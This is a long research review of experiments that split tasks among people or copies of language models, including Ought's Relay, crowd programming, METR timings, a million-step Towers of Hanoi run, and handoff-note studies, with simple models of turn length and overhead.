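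Having people improve each other's work helped with describing photographs. For each of 30 images, a chain of six people wrote and improved a description of up to 500 characters. Other workers rated the chains' final descriptions at 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.4 for the best ones by people working alone. The chains' descriptions were also longer, at 336 characters against 241, and the difference in length accounted for the whole difference in ratings.

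Workers spent about three and a half minutes on a description in either case. A text of 336 characters takes about 15 seconds to read, so workers in a chain had nearly all of that time left to improve it. Relay players with a ten-page document sometimes had no time left after reading it. The chains also had a safeguard that Relay lacked, which was that five people voted after each turn on whether the new version was better than the best one so far, and only the winner went on to the next writer.

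The results were more mixed when people invented names for six fictional companies. By the sixth turn, people who could see earlier suggestions produced better names on average (6.7 against 6.2). But for four of the six companies, the best name came from someone who had seen no suggestions. In one chain, for an online chat company, the first worker put "chat" in all five of her names, and so did the next two workers. When three people worked alone on names for the same company, only three of their 15 names contained the word.

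In the last experiment, workers tried to read 12 heavily blurred passages, with 16 people working on each passage in each condition. The chains got 65% of the words right and the separate workers 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One chain got only 30% right, although several people working alone read the same passage almost perfectly. The passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house", but the chain turned this into "Please do ask about anything you need me". By the eighth turn, the guesses for most words made some sense together, and the next eight people barely changed them.

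The blurred passage resembles Relay's step-number program, in which a wrong line survived until the 41st player. The workers had inherited a plausible mistake and had little reason to doubt it. Neither missing context nor too much material explains their failure, since the passage was only a few lines long and everyone in the chain could see all of it. One worker, commenting on a different passage, wrote that it was hard to see anything except the words already filled in.

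Little and colleagues suggested starting several chains separately and then continuing only the best one. For a puzzle with a single right answer, a second chain would also reveal a mistake as soon as the two answers differed. But running a second chain doubles the early work, and Relay's players were already spread over too many problems.

### Programming one function at a time

The experiment most like Relay used CrowdCode, a programming environment that LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues (2019) describe in *Microtask Programming*. Its users also had ten minutes per turn, but they did not have to read everything their predecessors had left. CrowdCode gave each worker one function or test, a description of what it should do, and definitions of the data types it used. A previous worker who had not finished might also have left pseudocode, a plain-language sketch of the remaining steps.

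A worker could add at most ten statements of code per turn. If she needed something that belonged in a separate function, she described it, and the software created tasks for other people to write and test it. The researchers introduced limits because people tended to keep working until a function was complete. In an early trial, one person spent 66 minutes on a single task.

A Relay player had complained that finding a bug often requires understanding the whole program. In CrowdCode, workers can trace a bug from function to function without any of them reading the whole program. Suppose a function for moving shapes fails its test because another function wrongly rejects rectangles. The person working on the first function can see what the second one returned. She replaces that value with the correct one and runs the test again. If it now passes, she submits her correction, and the software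 turns it into a new test for the second function. Somebody else then has to fix that function.

LaToza and colleagues split a programming project into small tasks for two crowds of developers, one of six and one of eight. Each crowd had five hours to build the core of a simple drawing program. Together they finished 1,008 tasks in 70 person-hours and wrote 490 lines of code and 2,920 lines of tests. Neither crowd completed the program. To make the code pass their own tests, the researchers had to change or add 13 lines for one crowd and 102 for the other.

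The ten-minute limit was rarely a problem. People ran out of time on about 26 of the roughly 1,160 tasks they started, and the median time was under five minutes for every type of task. This suggests that Relay's main problem was how much each player had to read and understand, and that better software could have reduced it.

Context still got lost. Workers reported 63 problems with the material they received, 43 of them from people turning someone else's test idea into code. One had to check that a function returned true for a "well-formed" element, but the person who wrote the idea had not defined the term. Those who listed test ideas also had no reason to keep their lists short, since other people would write the tests. This is partly why the crowds produced six times as much test code as program code.

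Inexperience mattered too, at least at the start. Reviewers gave people's first submissions an average of 2.8 out of 5, and sent 78% of them back for somebody else to redo. The median time rose from about a minute and a half to five and a half minutes when someone did a new type of task. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016), in *Chain Reactions*, likewise found that people did simple writing tasks faster straight after another of the same type. The CrowdCode developers had time to learn because they finished 72 tasks each on average, but most Relay players stopped after one or two turns.

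### Fourteen developers alone and fourteen in crowds

LaToza and colleagues had no control group either, but Aghayi and LaToza later ran a randomised comparison, reported in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming* (2022). They assigned 28 developers either to work alone or to join one of two crowds of seven. Everyone had 205 minutes to work on the same part of an online shop, which the researchers had divided into 39 testable behaviours. The crowds used a successor to CrowdCode with a limit of 15 minutes per task, while the developers working alone used their usual programming tools.

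| | Working alone | In a crowd of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 14 | 2 |
| Behaviours working at the end of a session | 5.3 of 39 | 29.5 of 39 |
| Behaviours per person-hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Time to the first line of code | 52 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Time to the first finished task | 164 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Code quality, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Seven people working alone would have implemented about 37 behaviours between them at the average rate, so the overhead multiplier was

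$$\frac{7 \times 5.28}{29.5} \approx 1.25.$$

This is a remarkably small loss from dividing a program among seven strangers, but it is uncertain because there were only two crowds and the speeds of people working alone varied more than tenfold, from 0.3 to 3.5 behaviours an hour. The difference in code quality was small enough to be due to chance.

Coordination took considerable effort despite the low multiplier. The crowd members spent about 40% of their time outside the programming and review tasks, including on questions, news about the project, breaks and switching between tasks. Only 54% of the code they submitted remained unchanged at the end of the session, because other people edited or replaced the rest.

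They made up for much of this by having less to learn. Each of them could see only the function she was working on. The lone developers started with 2,035 lines of existing code, and they explored it to find out how the project worked. Some also read up on a database service, although the researchers had given them a simple way to use it without doing so. (The gap in time to the first finished task exaggerates this advantage, because the first task was about 7 lines of code for crowd members and 51 for the others.)

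The benefits of that reading would come later, but the session ended after less than four hours. If we leave out the time before the first line of code and assume steady progress after that, the lone developers implemented about 2.0 behaviours an hour and the crowd members 1.4. The multiplier then rises to about 1.4, and it might rise further on a project lasting weeks. The lone developers had to work through a remote connection to the researchers' laptop, which probably slowed them down.

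Aghayi and LaToza did not count the work they did before the session began, when they decided how to divide the program and wrote a detailed description of each part. For Ought's question, this is the most important overhead. They mention an industrial project in which a designer and an engineer spent two weeks preparing work that took a crowd of six another four weeks. That is four person-weeks of preparation for 24 of programming, although some of the preparation was design work that any team would have had to do.

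In *Ask the Crowd* (2015), LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues point out that programmers have to share decisions that affect many parts of the code, which is especially hard when people come and go. The researchers had already made many of these decisions in the online-shop experiment, whereas Ought's participants had to make them during their own short turns. The low multiplier is therefore good evidence that people can work quickly on isolated parts once somebody who sees the whole task has divided it well, but it is weak evidence about groups in which nobody does.

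### Planning the division in advance

In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues organised paid experts into "flash teams", which work through a planned sequence of tasks and hand-overs. They ran a controlled experiment with 22 designers, user researchers and web developers in six teams. It compared flash teams with teams that had the same software but no plan beyond a single 13-hour block of time.

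The teams with a plan needed an average of 13 hours and 2 minutes of work, and the self-managed teams needed 23 hours and 47 minutes. Every team with a plan used fewer hours than any self-managed team. If there were three teams of each kind, chance alone would produce this result in 1 in 20 experiments.

Both kinds of team divided their work, so this experiment doesn't measure how much dividing it hurts performance. It does suggest that even experts with hours to spend lose a lot of time when they have to work out how to divide the work as they go. Mosaic and Relay participants had to do this too.

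A plan made in advance helps only as long as it fits the problem. Suppose a team plans to design an app, build it and then test it on users. If the tests show that people need a different kind of app, the team has to change the plan. A developer who knows only her own step may not realise that it has become pointless. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that fixed workflows constrain complex work. One reason, Bernstein said in Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'*, is that open-ended goals require people to adapt and re-plan, so nobody can define such goals beforehand and break them into thousands of independent parts.

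Participants in Ought's groups could write new sub-questions or change the approach whenever they liked, so rigid plans were not what slowed them. But the objection to rigid plans does limit how much Ought could have improved its results by having somebody plan the work first. Planning would probably have helped with a Project Euler puzzle, whose goal never changes, but it would help less with research, where people often find out halfway through that they have been asking the wrong question.

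### Skilled outsiders and the people who know the code

All of these experiments changed several things at once. A small comparison in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of missing context alone. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked outside contractors to fix issues in one of its code repositories and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained the code. Nobody split up the work, and the contractors could take over an hour.

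| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Score of contractor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 93 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (slightly changed for the contractor) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes | 0.75 |
| All four | 35 minutes | 356 minutes | 10 | 321 minutes | |

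A score of 0.75 or 1 meant that the maintainers could accept the fix as it was, and 0.25 meant that it needed small changes first. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files. A maintainer added them in about five minutes, while the contractor needed more than an hour and a half.

General inexperience does not explain these gaps well. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the people METR recruits to time its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average and must pass a qualification test. But they lacked some specific knowledge. METR noted questions such as "what is DVC?", about a tool the repository used. The maintainers may also have thought about some of the issues before starting the clock.

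The contractors needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. Four issues are only weak evidence, but they suggest that missing context adds a roughly fixed amount of time rather than multiplying the length of the task. If so, an outsider would need only about a third longer than a maintainer for a four-hour issue. But an outsider who had to stop after ten minutes would never reach the problem. Relay's puzzles didn't involve a large repository, so its players could start much sooner, though starting became harder as the notes and code grew.

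People need time to start even a task that requires little context. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts at its other tasks, most of which it had designed to be self-contained. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. At that rate, a ten-minute turn would leave 2.5 to 7.5 minutes for the problem. So short turns are a handicap when every turn begins with new material, even though Cheng and colleagues found that they did little harm when one person did all the pieces.

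METR also had both groups score attempted fixes, most of them by AI models. Contractors took about 8 minutes per fix, 2.3 times as long as the maintainers' 3.5 minutes. Being outsiders thus slowed the contractors much less when judging work than when doing it, which supports Ought's decision to move from producing answers to evaluating them. But the contractors were less reliable judges. Different maintainers' scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, while contractors' scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. The contractors disagreed even without the character limits that Ought had set its film-review judges, so longer quotations alone might not have brought Ought's judges into agreement.

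## Long tasks split among language models

Language models allow experiments that Ought could not practically run with people. Researchers can start thousands of copies of one model, choose exactly what text each copy receives, and rerun a task with a single change. The copies don't get tired, and groups of them don't differ in programming skill.

Ought returned to splitting tasks in this way about three years after its human experiments ended. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in which a developer splits a task into steps for a model, runs them on examples with known answers, finds the step that failed and improves it. For example, to identify the placebo used in a medical trial, the model first looks for the relevant passage and then describes the placebo. If the model confuses two experiments in the same paper, the developer can add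 a step that lists the experiments first.

On papers set aside for testing, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing placebos, from 53% to 70% for judging whether patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing research. Most of the improvement came from helping the model use long texts. But the developer understood the whole task and could check every answer, whereas Mosaic's participants had to work out how to divide a task without seeing all of it.

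### What isolation costs

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic came close to measuring the effect of isolation alone in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They had one model answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions in three ways: reasoning step by step, writing and answering sub-questions in a single text, and answering each sub-question in a separate context that left out the original question.

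| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed when researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% |

Writing the work as sub-questions barely lowered accuracy, and isolating them in separate contexts lowered it by about four percentage points. But the written reasoning became more faithful, meaning that it better reflected how the model reached its answer. A model that keeps its answer after someone corrupts the reasoning probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. Isolation also reduced the effect of misleading hints in the question, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. The hints lowered accuracy by 11.3 points with step-by-step reasoning and by 3.6 points with separate contexts.

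The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, which was also a risk for Mosaic's participants. One test question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members. After the sub-question "How many members does LostAlone have?", a second one such as "How many does the other one have?" would be unclear on its own because it doesn't name Guster. The researchers dealt with this by adding better examples to the model's instructions.

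### A million moves without a mistake

The most extreme split so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Their system, MAKER, used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position.

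One wrong move ruins the solution, as one failed step did under Ought's weakest-link rule. A model that is right 999 times in 1,000 will almost certainly fail somewhere in a million moves. MAKER therefore asked for several answers to each step and accepted the first one that was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers are the same, the vote picks the right one with probability

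$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

The effect is dramatic when $p$ is 0.999, which is roughly how accurate the model was when it kept its answers short.

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance that the vote gets a step wrong | Chance of finishing every step correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

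Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote reduces the error about a thousandfold and adds about one model call per step. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, so the system made a little over three million calls, and it solved the puzzle without a mistake.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. In a trial that ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step went wrong both times, so the assumption was mostly sound. But a few steps were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. MAKER discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were signs of confusion. Among answers longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), roughly one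 in ten was wrong. Discarding them also reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The Towers of Hanoi is easy to split, although a million steps is a remarkable length. Every prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so no agent had to work out what the steps should be. A Relay player with an equivalent strategy for step numbers would have had most of the solution already. The next agent also needs only the positions of the 20 disks, so the split loses no context. Each step has one correct answer, so a program can count votes by checking whether two answers match exactly, as two judges' opinions of a film review rarely do.

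Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. They also had agents propose ways to split a task and vote on them. This gave promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but people have long known how to split that task too.

### One agent against four kinds of team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four types of team on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their results without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, the agents discussed the task with each other. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and discussion between agents. Teams and single agents had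 the same tools and total computing budget.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
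| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

In relative terms, the best teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, and the worst did 70% worse at Minecraft. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was close to zero.

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. None has to wait for the others, and the coordinator combines what they find. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each action depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could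 already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages used up part of the budget. The two kinds of task were almost equal by the paper's measure of complexity (0.41 and 0.42), so complexity alone doesn't explain why teams improved results in financial analysis but worsened them in Minecraft.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold is less certain. The statistical effect behind it was no longer significant once they allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark, and there were only six benchmarks. Single agents were well below the threshold on command-line tasks, yet teams gained almost nothing there. (The software and command-line figures are also rough, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks.)

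Teams whose members checked each other's work usually did better than independent ones. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are estimates of the extra work that mistakes caused, based on records of what the agents did. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

Checking also takes effort. Centralised teams needed an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. On the curve Kim and colleagues fitted, going from three agents to six roughly triples the number of turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams on app development and found that tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. Total token use kept growing with team size.

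### More agents or more attempts

A team makes several attempts at a problem, which can help even if its members never talk, so a fair comparison gives a single agent several attempts too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine the answers.

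In one of the nine studies, pooling five agents' answers improved accuracy, and having the agents debate lost some of that gain. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average. A simple vote on the five agents' initial answers was right 74.7% of the time, but accuracy fell to 71.5% after they debated the question.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this when the agents all start with the same information. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) sets it out with a standard result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team writes on the basis of $C$. Then

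$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that had read everything could write the same messages itself and draw the same conclusion from them, so in principle it can always do at least as well as the team.

Real models do not use all of their input equally well. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports tests that combined tasks a model had solved in three out of three attempts when given each one separately. On most datasets, accuracy fell when the model received several of these tasks at once, although it rarely ran out of space. Splitting a long task can therefore help even though it adds no information, because each agent has less to keep track of.

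### How long a turn should be

Buck Shlegeris had wanted to know how the length of a turn affects the slowdown, but Relay used only ten-minute turns. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives a simple model of the trade-off between long and short turns. An agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up. Handing over to a fresh agent removes this burden but loses some information.

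Suppose each step adds $k$ tokens to an agent's context, and each token raises the chance of failure at a step by about $\lambda$. A hand-over uses a summary of $s$ tokens and adds a chance $h$ of failure through lost information. If every step gets a new agent, splitting does better than a single agent once the number of steps $L$ satisfies

$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that checks the transactions in a ledger, one per step. They assume $k = 400$, $s = 300$, $\lambda = 0.000005$ and $h = 0.02$. A fresh agent then fails at about 1% of steps, while the failure rate of a single agent that keeps everything in its context reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Under these assumptions, splitting the task works better from 22 steps onwards.

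For a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}},$$

or between four and five in this example. If hand-overs become four times as costly, the best turn becomes only twice as long. If they cost almost nothing, as in the Towers of Hanoi, one step per agent is best. But even a small loss matters there. If one hand-over in 10,000 lost something essential, a chain of a million steps would almost never succeed.

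Anchan and Sen tested the model on a real ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model. They measured the two effects separately and predicted that agents working for five steps each would overtake a single agent once tasks reached about ten steps. The split system succeeded more often than the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. They did not test shorter tasks, so they did not observe the crossover.

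### Taking over unfinished work

It is fairly clear what the next agent needs in the ledger task, but much less clear in software tasks. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 software problems and had a second agent take over. They varied what the second agent received besides the problem and the files. In the main study, the first agent always used the model Qwen, and the second used Qwen, Gemma or Devstral. The figures below are for the runs in which both agents used Qwen.

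| What the second agent received | Typical number of actions and results | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Files and a summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Files and notes under fixed headings | 55 | 50.8% |
| Files and a full record of the first agent's work | 41 | 52.5% |

Good notes nearly halved the second agent's work but had much less effect on its success rate. The overall success rates are inflated because the first agent had already solved the problem at 61 of the 181 points. Where real work remained, the three models tested as second agents solved 14% to 24% of problems from the files alone, and 24% to 28% with the most helpful notes or records.

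Agents also have trouble working side by side. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each tried to add a feature to the same program. For example, one might change how the program saves images while the other adds backups to the same code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features. According to *AECP* (2026), some agents ignored changes their partner had announced, and others promised changes and never made them. In both cases the message had arrived, so longer messages would not have solved the problem.

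### Notes written from notes

The closest equivalent to Relay with language models is an experiment in Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026). Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one of them, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. An attempt lasts 13 to 60 moves and earns up to five marks.

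One agent played each game eight times and remembered everything. In the relay, eight agents played once each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The rules fit in a note of this length. One of the weaker models won 96% of its games with a note written by the game's designer and fewer than 1% without a note.

All six models learned more slowly in the relay. After eight attempts, the relay did about as well as a single agent did after 2.5 to 4.1 attempts, depending on the model. It therefore needed about two to three times as many attempts to reach the same performance.

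Liu then varied what the agents passed on. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol in the second half of each chain, on the ten games where the relay had lowered its scores the most.

| What each new agent received | Average marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A short note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A short note based on the full record of all earlier games | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
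| Nothing new, because the same agent continued | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm when the new agent could read the full record. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. Choosing the games with the largest losses exaggerates the effect, but across all 56 games, letting the note-writer read the full record still recovered about 60% of the loss.

This happens because some rules become clear only after several games. An agent that sees a lamp blink once doesn't know that the blink matters and leaves it out of the note, so the next agent can't compare it with what happens in its own game. In GPT-6.1 Sol's notes, a correct fact was repeated in the next note 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Asking the agents to separate confirmed facts from open questions made little difference. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the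 score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because longer notes have room for observations the agents can't explain yet.

The result supports Stuhlmüller's early worry about problems that people solve by learning concepts over a long time. It also suggests that tidying the notes in a relay is riskier than it seemed.

### Copies and people

A task's structure should matter for people too, because it doesn't depend on who does the work. Three people could read news, filings and operational reports at the same time, but they would only get in each other's way while making a diorite wall. People and models both have trouble removing errors they inherit. In Liu's relays, 60% of the false statements in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes reappeared in the next note, much as the human chain kept its misreading of the blurred passage. People who join a project also need time to learn what others already know, as METR's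 contractors did.

Liu's agents could replace each other without loss because they were copies with the same skills, whereas a Relay player might pass a half-finished proof to somebody who didn't know the mathematics. Liu's design follows an earlier experiment in which chains of eight people who left messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts. But those players each had two lives and could pass on a route through the game, while Liu changed the layout every time.

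Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, and even models from different developers share many of them. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) examined three models that were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases, so voting helped less. People with different backgrounds may share fewer mistakes, but Ought's film-review judges disagreed so widely that their answers were difficult to combine.

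The largest practical difference between agents and people is reading speed. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, prompts containing the full record had a median length of 87,000 characters. An agent can take that in at once, and having the record saved so much later work that total token use fell by half or more. A person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly an hour, or almost six Relay turns, to read a prompt of that length before starting work.

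## What the experiments have in common, and how they have been read

People read more slowly than language models, so a record that helps a model would be too much for a Relay player to read. But reading speed doesn't explain why Ought's judges made mistakes about two short quotations, or why sixteen people kept a bad guess when they could all see a blurred passage. The table compares the main cases. Its last column is a judgement about the cause, because Ought never tested the possible causes separately.

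| Task | Limit on each worker | Who made the split | Check on the answer | Outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: SAT reading questions | 90 seconds per workspace | Participants | Known right answers | A few solved, at 1–2 hours or more against 5–10 minutes alone | Overhead used up the session |
| Relay: programming puzzles | 10 minutes | Players | Project Euler accepts or rejects the result | 4 of 40 solved | Long notes, hidden bugs, few turns per puzzle |
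| 650-character games: which expert is honest about a review | 650 characters, six questions | Judges | Organisers knew who was honest | No reliable success | Trees grew too large, good questions were hard to invent |
| Claim trees: claims about film reviews | 400–600 characters | An expert who had read the review | The expert's own opinion | Judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, at the best settings | Quotations lacked context, judges disagreed |
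| Blurred passages (Little and colleagues) | One turn | Nobody, since everyone saw the whole passage | The original text | 65% of words right, against 62% for separate readers | Readers kept earlier wrong guesses |
| Drawing program (LaToza and colleagues) | 10 minutes, one function or test | Participants, helped by software | Participants' own tests and reviews | Neither crowd finished in five hours | Unclear requests, inexperience at the start |
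| Online shop (Aghayi and LaToza) | 15 minutes, one function | Researchers, beforehand | Tests of 39 behaviours | About 1.25 times the person-time of working alone | Switching tasks, redoing each other's code |
| Towers of Hanoi (Meyerson and colleagues) | One move | Researchers, beforehand | A vote on every move | Over a million moves without a mistake | None |
| Text games with hidden rules (Liu) | One game, then a 300-character note | The researcher, beforehand | The game's score | Two to three times as many attempts as one agent | Unexplained clues dropped out of the notes |

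Workers did badly in Mosaic and Relay, where they had to work out how to divide the task themselves under tight limits. They did well in the online shop and the Towers of Hanoi, where researchers had divided the task beforehand. The comparison is biased in the researchers' favor, because they picked tasks they knew how to divide. Two other cases don't fit the pattern. In the film-review experiments, an expert who had read the whole review split up each argument, but the judges still rejected more than half of the true claims. Liu fixed every turn in advance, but the relays still learned slowly.

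A better predictor may be whether anyone could say in advance what one worker would need from another. In the Towers of Hanoi, a worker needed the position of 20 disks, and in the online shop, a function that behaved as described. Nobody could have listed in advance which details of a 5,000-character review a judge would need, or which blinking lamp would matter. Nine cases are too few to establish this, especially since they differ in many other ways.

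Ought looked for a way to let better-informed people plan the work. One of the strategies it collected for the 650-character games came from Paul Christiano and William Saunders. The judge always asked the experts what procedure she should use to choose between their answers, and then followed it. Both experts had read the text, so either could have planned better than she could. But one of them wanted her to fail, so she might get two competing procedures and need a way to choose between them.

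### Three ways to lose context

One Relay player opened a ten-page document that may have contained everything earlier players had tried, but he had no time left to use it. Shorter notes, longer turns and faster readers all help with this problem.

Ought's film-review judges could read everything they received in under half a minute, but they lacked context because no passage short enough to quote contained it. Ought found that some quotations were figurative or ironic, and that their literal meaning seemed more plausible without the rest of the review. Shortening the notes would help a Relay player but makes this problem worse.

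The alignment writer Vaniver (2019) had distinguished these two difficulties in an essay on Christiano's ideas. If workers must write out the state of a problem at every hand-over, the method is inefficient when the state is long and inadequate when it is too large to write out. Suppose nobody may write more than a page and the task calls for a 300-page report. Someone can collect 300 pages from other people, but she can't read what she is passing on, so she won't notice a bad page.

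People can also miss errors even when they have the evidence to catch them. Everyone in the chain could see the blurred passage, and every later Relay player could see the wrong line in the step-number program.

Explaining more may even do harm. Goldhaber and Evans cited an experiment in which people took turns with a tool and could pass on only limited advice. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early. Tests and independent second attempts protect better against inherited errors than longer quotations or tidier notes, which can repeat the mistake.

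### Where the time went

Dividing work also takes extra time even when no context is lost. People have to read the background, write notes, schedule the work, merge the results and often judge the same thing several times. Ought did not time these activities separately, so its data can't show which took the longest.

Participants have to catch up on earlier work and write notes in every turn, so halving the length of a turn roughly doubles the total time spent on both. METR's recordings of people starting short tasks suggest that these two steps can easily take up half of a ten-minute turn.

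Scheduling adds more to an experiment's length in days than to the hours people work. In the 650-character games, the tree that ran for over two months was probably idle for most of that time because no one had picked up the next assignment.

A fixed rule merges work quickly. The weakest-link rule combined the verdicts on a claim tree instantly, but it was also part of the reason more than half of the true claims were rejected. People who merge the work themselves lose time, as the online-shop crowds did when they rewrote much of each other's code.

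Having several people judge the same step multiplies the work each of them must do. Seven or eight people judged each step of a depth-2 claim tree, and each had to do the reading needed to judge it, even if that reading was short.

### When another turn stops helping

A simple model shows how reading and note-writing interact with the length of a turn. Let $T$ be the length of a turn, $r$ the time a newcomer needs to read in, and $w$ the time she needs to write notes for the next person. Her useful time is

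$$u = T - r - w.$$

Suppose a task takes one person 35 minutes. If a group does it in ten-minute turns, and each player spends four minutes reading and two writing, four minutes of each turn are left for the task itself. The group then needs nine turns, or 90 minutes, which is about 2.6 times as long as one person would take. A group with people to spare might accept that overhead. If four people did every turn and voted on the result, the task would take six person-hours.

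If the notes grow, and each player needs half a minute longer to read them than the last player did, the useful minutes per turn are 4, 3.5, 3 and so on, down to zero in the ninth turn. They add up to 18, about half of what the task needs, so the group never finishes, no matter how many people are waiting to play.

If reading time grows by $g$ each turn, and the first player has $u$ useful minutes, the most work a chain can ever do is

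$$\frac{u(u+g)}{2g}.$$

The formula is exact when $u$ is a multiple of $g$, as it is here. The limit grows roughly with the square of $u$, so a task that could never be finished at one turn length may be possible with slightly longer turns.

| Turn length | Reading time | Most useful work possible | Turns for the 35-minute task | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Stays at 4 minutes | No limit | 9 | 90 minutes |
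| 10 minutes | Grows by half a minute per turn | 18 minutes | Never finished | None |
| 12 minutes | Grows by half a minute per turn | 39 minutes | 9 | 108 minutes |
| 30 minutes | Grows by half a minute per turn | 588 minutes | 2 | 60 minutes |

These inputs are illustrative, because Ought didn't measure reading or writing time. The model is also too optimistic in leaving out the work players repeat and the bugs they introduce. It leaves out any tidying of the notes as well, which makes it too pessimistic.

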